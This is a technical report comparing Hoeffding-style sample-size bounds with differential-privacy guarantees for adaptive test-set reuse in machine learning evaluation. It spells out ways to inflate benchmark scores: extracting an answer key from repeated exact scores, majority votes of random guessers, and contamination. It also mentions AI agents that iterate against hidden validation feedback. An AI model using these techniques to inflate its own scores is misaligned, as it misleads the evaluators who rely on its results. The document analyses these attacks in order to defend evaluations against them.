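# How many test samples a reliable average needs: Hoeffding-style bounds compared with bounds from differential privacy

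## The problem: when a test-set average can be trusted

Evaluators of machine learning models usually give a model a set of test questions, grade each answer and report the mean grade. That mean describes the model's performance on those questions, but most readers want to know how it would do on other questions of the same kind. The two differ by chance, and a longer test usually brings them closer together. How long the test has to be depends on how close they need to be, how often the evaluator can tolerate being wrong, how many things the evaluator measures with the same test, and when someone decided to measure them.

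If every measurement was chosen before anyone saw the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of test samples needed, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of measurements. The inequality doesn't cover developers who look at one score and then choose what to try next. The general guarantees available to them come from differential privacy, a theory developed to protect people whose records are in databases. Under those guarantees, the number of samples needed usually grows with the square root of the number of measurements. Going from 100 measurements to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

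### The running case and its terms

An evaluator draws n test items, called examples, independently from a large supply and gives them to a model. A grader marks each answer between 0 and 1. The evaluator wants the average mark to be within 0.1 of the average over the whole supply, and accepts a 5% chance that it won't be. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) uses the same two numbers to compare methods. In this report, a query is something the evaluator asks about the test.

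| Term | Meaning | In the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Population value | The expectation of a query over the distribution that the examples come from | The model's average grade over the whole supply, say 0.71 |
| Sample (test set), n | The n independent examples held out for evaluation | 1,000 examples |
| Query; k | Something asked of the sample; k is the number of queries | "What is model A's accuracy?" |
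| Statistical query | A query that averages a function with values in [0,1] over single examples | The mean of 1,000 grades |
| Sensitivity, Δ | The most a query's value can change when one example changes | 0.001 |
| Tolerance, α | The largest acceptable distance between the reported answer and the population value | 0.1, so a report of 0.75 is good enough |
| Failure probability, β | The allowed chance that at least one answer misses its tolerance | 0.05 |
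| Analyst | Whoever or whatever chooses the queries | The developer who submits models |
| Mechanism | The procedure that holds the sample and answers the queries, possibly with added noise | The evaluation server |
| Transcript | The full record of queries and answers | Every submitted model with its reported score |

The sensitivity of 0.001 follows from a short calculation. If q(x) is the grade on example x, the sample value of the query is

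q(S) = (q(x₁) + q(x₂) + … + q(xₙ)) / n.

If we replace one example, xⱼ, with another, x′, the other terms don't change, so the average moves by (q(x′) − q(xⱼ))/n. Both grades are between 0 and 1, so it moves by at most 1/n. Other summaries can change far more. For example, if 501 of 1,001 right-or-wrong grades are 0 and 500 are 1, the median is 0. Changing a single 0 to a 1 makes the median 1, so its sensitivity is 1 however long the test is.

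A reported answer a can be wrong about the sample average q(S) or about the population value q(P). A mechanism has sample accuracy if, with probability at least 1 − β, all k of its answers satisfy |a − q(S)| ≤ α. It has population accuracy if the same holds for |a − q(P)|. A mechanism that reports exact averages has perfect sample accuracy but may not have population accuracy. One that answers 0.5 to every query cannot lead anyone to overfit to the accidents of the sample, but its answers are useless. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, presents differential privacy as a way to move between these extremes. The mechanism gives up a little sample accuracy, and in return the sample averages of the analyst's queries stay near their population values.

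Both kinds of accuracy must hold for every possible analyst. In *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015), the analyst chooses the population before the mechanism receives its sample. Population accuracy must therefore hold even when the analyst knows every correct answer and tries to make the mechanism err.

### Ten models scored once, and one model revised many times

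Suppose a laboratory has ten finished models. It draws a fresh test set, scores each model once and publishes the ten scores. The models were fixed before the sample was drawn, so none of them could have been fitted to it. If the test set is large enough for all ten scores to be within tolerance at once, the laboratory can pick the best model afterwards and still trust its score, because that score is one of the ten. Some common selection practices fit this pattern, since a team can write down the plan in advance. For example, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) recounts that the team behind BERT, Google's 2018 language model, ran several random restarts for the smaller tasks in the GLUE language benchmark and kept the one that did best on the development set.

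Suppose a developer submits a model to a server that returns its test-set score, 0.68. The developer changes the training recipe, gets 0.70, and keeps the change. The next change gets 0.69, so the developer drops it, and this goes on for months. These queries are adaptive, because each new model depends on earlier scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) points out that the model and the test set are then no longer independent, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly. The developer can also be an AI agent. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studies agents that edit a training script, train a model, receive feedback from a validation set they cannot open, and decide what to try next.

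Keeping the examples secret does not solve this, because the scores carry information about the sample. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a case in which an analyst sees only averages. The data have d attributes, all pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1, so every weighted combination of them has a population average of 0. The analyst, looking for a combination with a high average, asks for the sample average of each attribute and gives the attribute a weight of +1/√d if that average is positive or −1/√d if it is negative. On the same sample, the resulting combination has an expected average of √(2d/(πn)).

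With 1,000 examples and 100 attributes that comes to about 0.25. Each single average had strayed from zero by only about 0.025, but the analyst lined up a hundred small errors so that they all pointed the same way. The first hundred queries could have been fixed in advance, and only the last one was adaptive. (These attributes can take values outside [0,1]. Dwork and colleagues show that cutting off the extremes and rescaling leaves the effect in place when d is large enough.)

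Competition organisers know the problem. Kaggle, which runs machine learning contests, computes its live leaderboard on one part of the test data and its final ranking on another part, whose scores stay hidden until the end. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract puzzles, have acknowledged that by 2024 they had reported roughly 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks. Reporting that many scores makes overfitting possible but doesn't prove that it happened, and Bertran and colleagues note that heavily reused benchmarks have often stayed informative. The guarantees still have to cover the analyst with the hundred attributes, because the evaluator seldom knows which kind of analyst they are dealing with.

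One safe remedy, called sample splitting, is to use a fresh part of the data for every query, so that each query is evaluated on examples that had no influence on it. The amount of data needed then grows in proportion to the number of queries, k.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy began with a different concern about averages, which is that publishing them can reveal one person's data. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) gives the example of a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees, hires one more person, and updates the figure to $505,000. Anyone can now calculate that the new employee earns $630,000. Exact test scores can reveal answers in the same way. Suppose a developer can read a test's n yes-or-no questions but has no answer key. The developer submits a full set of guesses, then changes the guess on the first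 question and submits again. The score goes up or down by exactly 1/n, which reveals the first answer. Repeating this for each question reveals the whole key after n + 1 submissions, and the developer can then score 1.0 with a model that has learned nothing.

The definition rules this out by limiting what any single example can do to the output. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two samples S and S′ that differ in one example, and for every set E of possible outputs,

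Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

The samples are held fixed here, and the probability is over the mechanism's random choices. When an analyst asks a series of queries, the output is the whole transcript, and the inequality must hold for any strategy the analyst follows. When ε and δ are both 0, the output cannot depend on the data, and the restriction weakens as ε grows. The δ term allows for rare failures and must be very small. A mechanism that publishes one randomly chosen example in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so a δ of that size protects very little. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, stress that differential privacy is a definition, not an algorithm. Many mechanisms can satisfy it, and some are much more accurate than others.

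Fioretto and colleagues first illustrate the definition with an old survey trick. A respondent who faces an embarrassing yes-or-no question flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/4. Changing one person's true answer changes the probability of any reply by a factor of at most 3, so the survey is differentially private with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0. Nobody can be certain of a person's true answer from their reply, but the group average can still be estimated. If a fraction p has the trait, the expected share of "yes" replies is 1/4 + p/2, so a share of 40% suggests that p is about 30%.

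Test questions contain no private information, but Bassily and colleagues say this kind of stability is desirable even when the data do not concern people. This is because overfitting and a breach of privacy both require an output that depends heavily on particular examples. Nissim (2017), in *Generalization and Privacy*, describes the most extreme overfitted query, which has the value 1 on every example in the sample and 0 on everything else. Its sample average is 1, but its population value is 0 if the supply of possible examples is endless. A differentially private procedure could not reliably produce that query, because changing one example would always change the query.

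The same reasoning applies to milder cases. If we replace one example with a fresh draw and rerun the whole process of choosing a query, differential privacy ensures that each query is chosen with nearly the same probability as before. The removed example now has no part in the choice, yet its average grade under the chosen query is nearly the same as when it was in the sample. So the chosen query grades examples in the sample much like examples from the population. Transfer theorems make this precise by deriving population accuracy from differential privacy and sample accuracy together.

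Two further properties make the definition usable even when nobody knows the analyst's strategy. The first is post-processing, which means that anything computed from a differentially private output, without going back to the sample, is differentially private with the same ε and δ. The developer's fifth model is computed from four noisy scores and training data unrelated to the test set, so it is also a differentially private function of the sample, whatever strategy the developer used.

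The other is composition, which governs how the privacy cost adds up over many answers. In the simplest accounting, k answers that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (kε, kδ)-differentially private. Dwork and colleagues also quote a sharper rule. For any δ′ > 0, the k answers together are (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private, with

ε′ = ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

and this holds even when the analyst chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. For small ε the first term dominates, so the cost grows roughly as √k. With ε = 0.01 per answer and δ′ = one in a million, 100 answers cost about 0.54 and 1,000 answers about 1.76, where simple addition gives 1 and 10. For ten answers simple addition is still the better of the two, at 0.1 against 0.17.

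A noisy server illustrates where the square root comes from. Suppose the server adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every score. The noise hides a change of 0.001, the effect of one example in a thousand, but the score is still useful to an evaluator who can tolerate an error of 0.1. However, a developer can request the same score repeatedly and average the replies. If the noise is independent, averaging k replies divides the noise's standard deviation by √k, so 400 replies reduce it from 0.02 to 0.001. The developer's ability to detect the effect of a single example therefore grows with the square root of the number of replies.

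### Independent draws from the right distribution

All the bounds, both the classical ones and those from differential privacy, assume that the examples are independent draws from the distribution the evaluator cares about. Test builders can violate this assumption in ordinary ways. If someone writes ten paraphrases of each of 100 questions, the test has 1,000 items, but if a model always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the average varies as much as an average of 100. The formulas still work if n counts the original questions. Two other failures are worse because a larger n does not reduce them.

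The first is contamination, where test examples end up in a model's training data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats this as the most direct form of benchmark gaming, though it can also happen by accident. A contaminated model depends on the test sample before the server has answered any queries. Because this dependence did not come through the mechanism, adding noise to the scores cannot limit it. A model that has memorised the answer key scores 1.0 on its first submission, and making the test ten times longer does not help if the extra examples leaked too.

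A test-set average can also mislead when the population has changed or was never the right one. Researchers have rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used image recognition benchmarks, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* attributes most of the drop to a shift in the distribution and little to adaptive overfitting. A bound on sampling error does not account for such a shift. If a model's population value is 0.90 on the old distribution and 0.78 on the one where people will use it, a million examples from the old distribution will give an average very close to 0.90, which differs from 0.78 by more than the tolerance of 0.1.

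## Proofs for questions fixed in advance, and why they fail for adaptive ones

### One query

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a bound on how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expectation. For a statistical query q that the evaluator chose before drawing the sample, it reads

Pr[|q(S) − q(P)| ≥ α] ≤ 2 exp(−2nα²).

This holds for every sample size and for any distribution of grades between 0 and 1, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how hard the questions are or how much the grades vary. The size of the supply doesn't matter either.

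To prove it, let Dᵢ = q(xᵢ) − q(P) be the amount by which the grade on example i exceeds the population value. The sample average is too high by α or more exactly when D₁ + … + Dₙ ≥ nα. For any positive number λ, this is the same event as exp(λ(D₁ + … + Dₙ)) ≥ exp(λnα). Markov's inequality says that a non-negative random quantity reaches a level t with probability at most its expectation divided by t. Applied here, it gives

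Pr[q(S) − q(P) ≥ α] ≤ exp(−λnα) · E[exp(λ(D₁ + … + Dₙ))].

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Since the examples are independent and the query is fixed, the Dᵢ are independent, so the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations. Each Dᵢ has expectation zero and stays within an interval of length 1, so E[exp(λDᵢ)] is at most exp(λ²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma. (The 8 appears because a quantity confined to an interval of length 1 has variance at most 1/4.) The right-hand side is therefore at most exp(−λnα + nλ²/8).

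We can choose λ freely, and λ = 4α gives the smallest bound, exp(−2nα²). The same argument with the signs reversed bounds the chance that the average is too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

To find the sample size, we require 2 exp(−2nα²) ≤ β and take logarithms:

n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2α²).

In the running case, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.689, and dividing by 0.02 gives 184.4, so the evaluator needs 185 examples. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the requirement for the same single query to 4,612 examples, about 25 times as many. Reducing the failure probability has a much smaller effect. With the tolerance still at 0.1, cutting that probability from 5% to 0.1% raises the requirement only from 185 to 381.

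### Many queries fixed in advance

Suppose the evaluator fixes k queries and wants all k answers to be within tolerance at once. The union bound allows each query a failure probability of β/k, and putting β/k in place of β gives

n ≥ ln(2k/β) / (2α²).

Bassily and colleagues note that the ln k term corresponds to the Bonferroni correction, the standard adjustment in classical statistics for testing many hypotheses. The laboratory with ten finished models needs 300 examples to trust all ten scores. It would need 415 for 100 models and 645 for 10,000, since each tenfold increase in k adds about 115 examples. A test set of 1,000 examples is enough for about 12 million queries if the laboratory writes them all down before drawing the sample.

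Extra queries require few additional examples because of the exponential in the proof. Chebyshev's inequality, an older bound that uses only the variance, gives a failure probability of at most 1/(4nα²) per query. It would require 500 examples for one query but 50,000 for 100 queries, because the bound falls only in proportion to 1/n.

The union bound makes no assumption about how the queries relate to each other, so it still holds when 100 models make nearly the same mistakes, but it then requires more data than necessary. If one model were submitted under 100 names, 185 examples would be enough, but the formula would still give 415. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, describes a common version of this problem. Eight models combined with five prompts give 40 conditions and 780 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons are strongly correlated because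 they share the same test items, so a basic correction is too conservative. For significance tests on at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the correlation.

### Where Hoeffding's bound asks for too much

Hoeffding's lemma allows for the largest variance that grades in [0,1] can have, which is 1/4. Right-or-wrong grades reach it only when the model is right half the time. For a model with a population value of 0.95, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, about a fifth of that. Bernstein's inequality makes use of the variance σ²:

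Pr[|q(S) − q(P)| ≥ α] ≤ 2 exp(−nα² / (2σ² + 2α/3)).

With σ² = 0.0475 and a tolerance of 0.1, Bernstein's inequality requires 60 examples, where Hoeffding's requires 185. The saving grows as the tolerance shrinks. At α = 0.02, Bernstein's inequality requires 1,000 examples and Hoeffding's 4,612. For a model that is right half the time, however, Bernstein's inequality requires 210 examples at α = 0.1, more than Hoeffding's 185. With right-or-wrong grades and that tolerance, it requires fewer examples than Hoeffding's only when the population value is above about 0.68 or below about 0.32. The evaluator also needs a reason to believe in advance that the variance is small, because the sample size must be chosen before there are any grades from which to estimate the variance.

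When answers are graded right or wrong, an evaluator doesn't need a general inequality. The number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, so a computer can find exactly which population values are compatible with a given score, a range called the Clopper–Pearson interval. Suppose a model answers all 30 questions on a test correctly. If its population value were p, the chance of this would be p³⁰, which is below 2.5% when p is below 0.884. The exact 95% interval therefore runs from 0.884 to 1, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit of only 0.752.

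### Error bars on small test sets

Most evaluators who report error bars treat the average as normally distributed instead of using either method. They report p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of correct answers. For a model that is right half the time, this gives a margin of 0.1 with 97 examples, about half the number Hoeffding's inequality requires. The central limit theorem justifies the approximation for large n, but many current benchmarks are small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a competition-mathematics test with 15 problems and a machine learning engineering benchmark with 75 tasks.

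Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing each model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, and counted how often the normal-approximation interval contained it. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so the failure probability was 7.5% instead of 5%. On very short tests, the formula can break down completely. If a model gets every question right, its interval has zero width because p̂(1 − p̂) is zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, and they consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval too wide. They accept that the normal approximation works with thousands of examples, but object that nobody can tell beforehand how many are enough and that the alternatives are just as easy to compute.

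The Wilson interval is roughly what the evaluator would get by adding two correct and two incorrect answers to the data, which pulls its centre towards 1/2. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compares it with the normal approximation for a classifier that finds 88% of the cases it should find. With 300 cases the two intervals are nearly the same, 0.843–0.917 for the normal approximation and 0.838–0.912 for Wilson. With 30 cases the normal approximation gives 0.763–0.996 and Wilson gives 0.719–0.955.

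Later work mostly supports this advice. In Anglin's simulations, with samples of 10 to 250, the normal approximation and the basic percentile bootstrap were also among the least accurate methods. The bootstrap resamples the test results many times and takes the interval from the resampled averages. Arawjo, who studied tests of 15 to 100 items, recommends the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score and advises against bootstrap intervals. Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about how to compare two models on the same questions. Arawjo found that an older and much faster method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and better control of false positives than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method.

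These intervals are good for reporting a result but less suited to guaranteeing accuracy in advance, because a Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% in most situations but not always. Intervals from Hoeffding's inequality and the Clopper–Pearson method are wider because they guarantee at least 95% coverage.

The choice of interval matters less than whether the examples are independent. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated by changing the details in templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Intervals that assumed independence were equally wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

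A standard formula from survey sampling shows that if each source supplies V problems, and results on problems from the same source have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (V − 1)ρ. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so with ten problems per template the factor is about 7.7, and 100 problems give about as much precision as 13 independent ones. An evaluator can estimate ρ from a pilot. When Qiu scored a single attempt per problem, widening the intervals by this formula brought their coverage back to between 93% and 98%. It did not fully restore coverage for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

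### The step that needs a fixed query

All of these methods, including the better intervals, assume that the query does not depend on the sample. Hoeffding's proof uses this assumption in one step, where the expectation of the product becomes a product of expectations and each Dᵢ has expectation zero. Both claims can be false if the analyst chose q after seeing answers computed from x₁, …, xₙ. As Nikolov and Lucas (2018) also explain in *Adaptive Data Analysis via DP*, the terms of the average may no longer be independent, and the average may no longer be an unbiased estimate.

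A test with a single yes-or-no question can show the bias. Suppose a fair coin decides the correct answer, and one model always answers yes while another always answers no. Each model has a population value of 1/2. An analyst who learns which model was right and submits it again will always see a score of 1. For this query D₁ is always +1/2, so its expectation is 1/2 rather than zero, and the lemma doesn't apply.

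Here the union bound would still work with a larger test, because the analyst chose between two models that anyone could have listed beforehand. The problem arises when the analyst can choose from a very long list. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, for any one query, few of the possible samples are misleading. But every sample is misleading for some queries, and an analyst can use answers about the sample to find such a query.

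### A majority vote of random guessers

A similar attack to the one on the hundred noise attributes needs only accuracy scores. Suppose a coin flip decides the yes-or-no answer to each test question, and the server reports exact scores. On new questions of this kind, every model is right half the time on average, so every query has a population value of 1/2.

The analyst submits k models, with k odd, that answer every question at random. If a model scores below 1/2, the analyst reverses all its answers, which turns a score of 0.49 into 0.51. The analyst then submits a final model that answers each question by majority vote of the k guessers, after the reversals. The analyst can build this model without seeing the test questions, because the model can run the guessers on whatever question it receives.

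A random guesser's score varies around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). After the reversals, all the deviations are upward, and their average size is about 1/√(2πn). With 1,000 questions this is 0.0126, so a typical guesser now scores about 0.513, a small edge that chance alone could produce.

On any one test question, then, each guesser is right with probability of about 1/2 + 1/√(2πn), and the guessers are right or wrong independently of one another. The expected number of correct votes exceeds k/2 by k/√(2πn). The standard deviation of that number is about √k/2, so the correct side leads by √(2k/(πn)) standard deviations. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the expected score of the final model is

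Φ(√(2k/(πn))) ≈ 1/2 + (1/π)·√(k/n),

where the approximation holds when k is much smaller than n. The overestimate grows with √k because the guessers' small edges add up in proportion to k, while the noise in the vote grows only as √k.

With 1,000 questions and 101 guessers, the final model scores about 0.60 on the test and 0.50 on any other questions. As with the noise attributes, only the last query is adaptive, and Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound fail only for that query. A test of 415 examples suffices for 100 fixed queries, but if the queries were 99 guessers and then their vote, the vote would score about 0.65, well outside the tolerance. A test of 645 examples suffices for 10,000 fixed queries, but the vote of 9,999 guessers would score about 0.999.

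To keep the error from this attack below α, the evaluator needs n to be at least about k/(π²α²). At α = 0.1 that is roughly ten examples per query, or 1,000 examples for 100 queries and 100,000 for 10,000 queries.

The union bound also shows why the attack cannot do much better. The analyst keeps or reverses each of k guessers, so the final vote is one of 2ᵏ possible models, all of which could be listed before drawing the sample. Replacing the number of queries with 2ᵏ in the formula gives (k ln 2 + ln(2/β))/(2α²), which is about 3,650 examples for 100 guessers. The required sample size now grows linearly with k because the logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k.

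Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a slightly weaker version for competition leaderboards, in which the analyst discards the guessers that score below 1/2 instead of reversing them. This loses about half the votes, which shrinks the overestimate by a factor of about √2 but doesn't change how it grows. They prove that the overestimate is of order √(k/n) with probability at least 2/3, even if the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n. On a test of 1,000 questions, 1/√n is about 0.03, so rounding scores to the nearest percentage point gives no real protection. Kaggle at the time rounded to five decimal places.

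Honest developers don't submit coin flips, but Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) point out in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the final model closely resembles the output of common techniques for combining models. Boosting, for example, gives more weight to models that scored better. A team that combines its best-scoring models and reports the combination's score on the same test set is doing a mild version of the same thing.

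The attack is also weaker when each test question has more than two possible answers. Feldman and colleagues consider an analyst who knows nothing about the labels of a test with m classes. They prove that reaching a given overestimate takes at least on the order of m times as many queries as with two classes, up to logarithmic factors and as long as k is small compared with n/m. This protection is only partial because analysts usually know something about the labels. If a good model has already narrowed each difficult question down to two likely answers, the analyst is nearly in the two-class case.

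Feldman and colleagues report that, for two classes, the largest error that k adaptive queries can produce in exact averages is √(k/n), up to constants, and that an attack achieves it. With k fixed queries, the error would be of order √(ln(k)/n). Bassily and colleagues state that exact averages are therefore guaranteed to be accurate to within α only when n is at least of order k/α².

### Sample splitting

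Sample splitting makes Hoeffding's proof valid for adaptive queries. The evaluator divides the sample into k parts and answers the j-th query using only the j-th part. The analyst may choose that query using all the earlier answers, but those answers came from other parts. Conditional on the earlier parts, the query is fixed and the j-th part is still a set of independent draws, so every step of the proof holds.

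Each part must be large enough to allow for all k queries, which makes the total

n ≥ k · ln(2k/β) / (2α²).

For 100 queries this is 100 × 415 = 41,500 examples, and for 10,000 queries it is about 6.5 million. The guarantee holds against any analyst, including one who knows the whole population, but few evaluators can collect that many examples.

Feldman and Steinke (2017) note in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* that, in the worst case, computing every answer as an exact average over the whole sample gives the same guarantee as splitting the sample into k parts and using one for each answer. An adaptive analyst can remove all the advantage of using n examples per answer instead of n/k.

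An evaluator needs far fewer examples if the queries come in batches. Suppose a developer submits 20 models, waits for all the scores, uses them to design the next 20, and stops after five rounds. The models within a round are fixed, so all 20 can share one part of the data. Five parts of 415 examples each, 2,075 in total, are then enough for the same 100 queries.

### Whether the answers have to be random

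Exact averages and sample splitting are deterministic, so the same sample and queries always produce the same answers. Methods based on differential privacy add random noise, which lets them answer roughly n² adaptive queries from n examples at a constant tolerance, while splitting can answer at most a number proportional to n. Could a better deterministic rule do as well as the methods that add noise?

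In *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved that for every deterministic mechanism there is a population and an analyst with unlimited computing power who forces an error above 0.1 with probability at least 9/10. The population has 20n equally likely examples, and the analyst asks at most on the order of n log n yes-or-no queries. The first version of the paper, in July 2026, covered only two special cases. They obtained the general proof with ChatGPT.

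The attack finds the server's sample by elimination. Because the mechanism is deterministic, the analyst can run a copy of it on every sample the server might hold and rule out those that would have produced different answers from the ones received. The hard part is finding queries whose answers rule out many samples at once. The analyst orders the N examples in the population and considers queries that assign 1 to the first j examples and 0 to the rest. For any sample, an accurate answer must be near 0 when j = 0 and near 1 when j = N.

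Increasing j by one changes the query's value on a single example. If the mechanism's answer depends only on the query's values on its own sample, the change can affect the answer only when the sample contains that example. The candidates therefore cannot all move from answers below 0.5 to answers above 0.5 at the same point in the line. At some query in the line the candidates disagree substantially, and the server's reply to that query eliminates at least a tenth of them. The analyst separately handles examples that appear in most of the remaining candidates. There are Nⁿ candidates at the start, so on the order of n log N queries are enough to identify the sample, unless the mechanism has already given an inaccurate answer. The analyst can then ask for the average of a function that is 1 on the sample and 0 elsewhere.

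A mechanism could also read the whole description of the query and react to values outside its sample. Cohen and colleagues deal with this by hiding the values that matter among an enormous number of random ones. For n = 1,000, their formulas give about 94,000 queries and a space of possible examples so large that specifying one takes billions of bits. The theorem therefore rules out a deterministic method that works for every kind of data, but not one that works only for simpler data. Such methods exist when the number of possible examples is small enough compared with n, although they take far too long to run.

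Random noise defeats the search because the analyst's copies no longer reproduce the server's answers, but the mechanism needs enough random bits. If it uses b bits, the analyst can try every setting of them along with every sample, and the attack succeeds after on the order of n log n + b queries. Answering n² queries therefore takes about n² random bits.

Real analysts, however, have limited computing power. Assuming that secure pseudorandom generators exist, Cohen and colleagues construct an efficient deterministic mechanism that answers about n² adaptive queries from any such analyst. The mechanism uses half of the sample to produce noise and the other half to answer the queries. It gets its first random bits from the order in which the examples happened to arrive, by comparing pairs of blocks and recording which comes first in dictionary order. A pseudorandom generator then stretches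 these bits into as much noise as the server needs. An evaluation server can likewise take its noise from an ordinary cryptographic generator, as long as the analyst cannot learn the seed.

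## Proofs for adaptive questions through differential privacy

Hoeffding's proof assumes that the query does not depend on the sample. Differential privacy allows some dependence but limits how closely the query can fit the sample, enough to prove that the answers are accurate for the population.

### One query chosen by a private procedure

Suppose a procedure M takes the sample S and outputs one statistical query q. M could be the whole process by which a developer uses differentially private scores to arrive at a model, since post-processing keeps that process private. When M is (ε, δ)-differentially private,

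|E[q(S)] − E[q(P)]| ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ,

where the expectations are over the draw of the sample and M's random choices. With ε = 0.05 and a negligible δ, the right-hand side is about 0.051, so choosing a model by its scores inflates its expected score by at most about five percentage points. It makes no difference how many models the developer could have chosen from.

To prove this, pick one example xᵢ from the sample and draw one extra example x′ from the population. Let S′ be the sample with x′ in place of xᵢ, and let q′ be the query that M chooses when it runs on S′. Since S and S′ differ in one example, M chooses each query with nearly the same probability in both cases. For any threshold z, therefore,

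Pr[q(xᵢ) > z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[q′(xᵢ) > z] + δ.

The expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the integral of these probabilities as z runs from 0 to 1, so integrating both sides gives E[q(xᵢ)] ≤ e^ε · E[q′(xᵢ)] + δ.

The example xᵢ had no part in the choice of q′. For q′ it is just a fresh draw from the population, as x′ is for q, so E[q′(xᵢ)] = E[q(x′)] = E[q(P)]. Averaging over all the examples in the sample gives

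E[q(S)] ≤ e^ε · E[q(P)] + δ.

Since q(P) is at most 1, the right-hand side exceeds E[q(P)] by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. Applying the same argument to 1 − q gives the bound in the other direction. The terms Dᵢ had expectation zero in Hoeffding's proof, but here the average of their expectations can differ from zero by at most this small amount.

Bassily and colleagues credit the connection to Frank McSherry, who had noticed it by 2008. Dwork and colleagues call it folklore. The inequality bounds only the average gap, which isn't enough for an evaluator. A procedure would satisfy it even if its chosen query were 0.3 too high on half of all samples and 0.3 too low on the other half. Markov's inequality can convert some bounds on averages into bounds on probabilities, but Dwork and colleagues point out that the sample size would then grow polynomially with 1/β instead of logarithmically.

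Dwork and colleagues prove a much stronger result for the case where δ is 0. Suppose that, for each query, the chance of drawing a misleading sample is at most β. If M is (ε, 0)-differentially private with ε ≤ √(ln(1/β)/(2n)), the chance that the sample is misleading for the query M chooses is at most 3√β. Hoeffding's failure probability of 2 exp(−2nα²) therefore becomes 3√2 · exp(−nα²). In the running case, a query that M selects with ε just below 0.1 needs 445 examples, compared with 185 for a fixed query.

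This works for one query, but many queries require a large sample. With δ = 0, the privacy losses of k answers add up, and the resulting mechanism needs a sample of order k/α², which is no better than sample splitting. Reducing the dependence on k to √k requires the sharper composition rule, which requires δ to be positive.

### The transfer theorem

Jung and colleagues proved a transfer theorem that allows a positive δ and covers all k queries at once. Suppose a mechanism's whole transcript is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Suppose also that, except with probability β₀, all its answers are within α₀ of the sample averages. Then for every analyst and any positive numbers c and d, all the answers are within

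α₀ + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the population values, except with probability at most

β₀/c + δ/d.

Whoever applies the theorem can choose c and d. Larger values reduce the failure probability but use up more of the tolerance. For example, with α₀ = 0.04, ε = 0.04, β₀ = δ = 0.0001 and c = d = 0.005, the population error is at most 0.096, except with probability 0.04. This meets the evaluator's requirements in the running case. The number of queries doesn't appear in either formula. It matters only because it is harder to make a mechanism both private and accurate when it answers more queries.

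The proof depends on what someone could infer about the sample from the transcript of queries and answers alone. Bayes' rule determines how probable each possible sample is, given the transcript. A query's conditional mean is its average value over these possible samples, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a coin flip decides the correct answer to each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an analyst submits one fixed model, whose population value is therefore 0.5. If the server reports exactly 0.54, every sample that fits the transcript has an average of 0.54, so the conditional mean is also 0.54. If the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 and reports 0.54, the conditional mean is only about 0.515. Much of the excess over 0.5 probably came from the noise, so the analyst learns less about the sample from the report.

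An answer's population error is at most its distance from the conditional mean plus the distance from the conditional mean to the population value. Jung and colleagues use sample accuracy to bound the first distance and privacy to bound the second.

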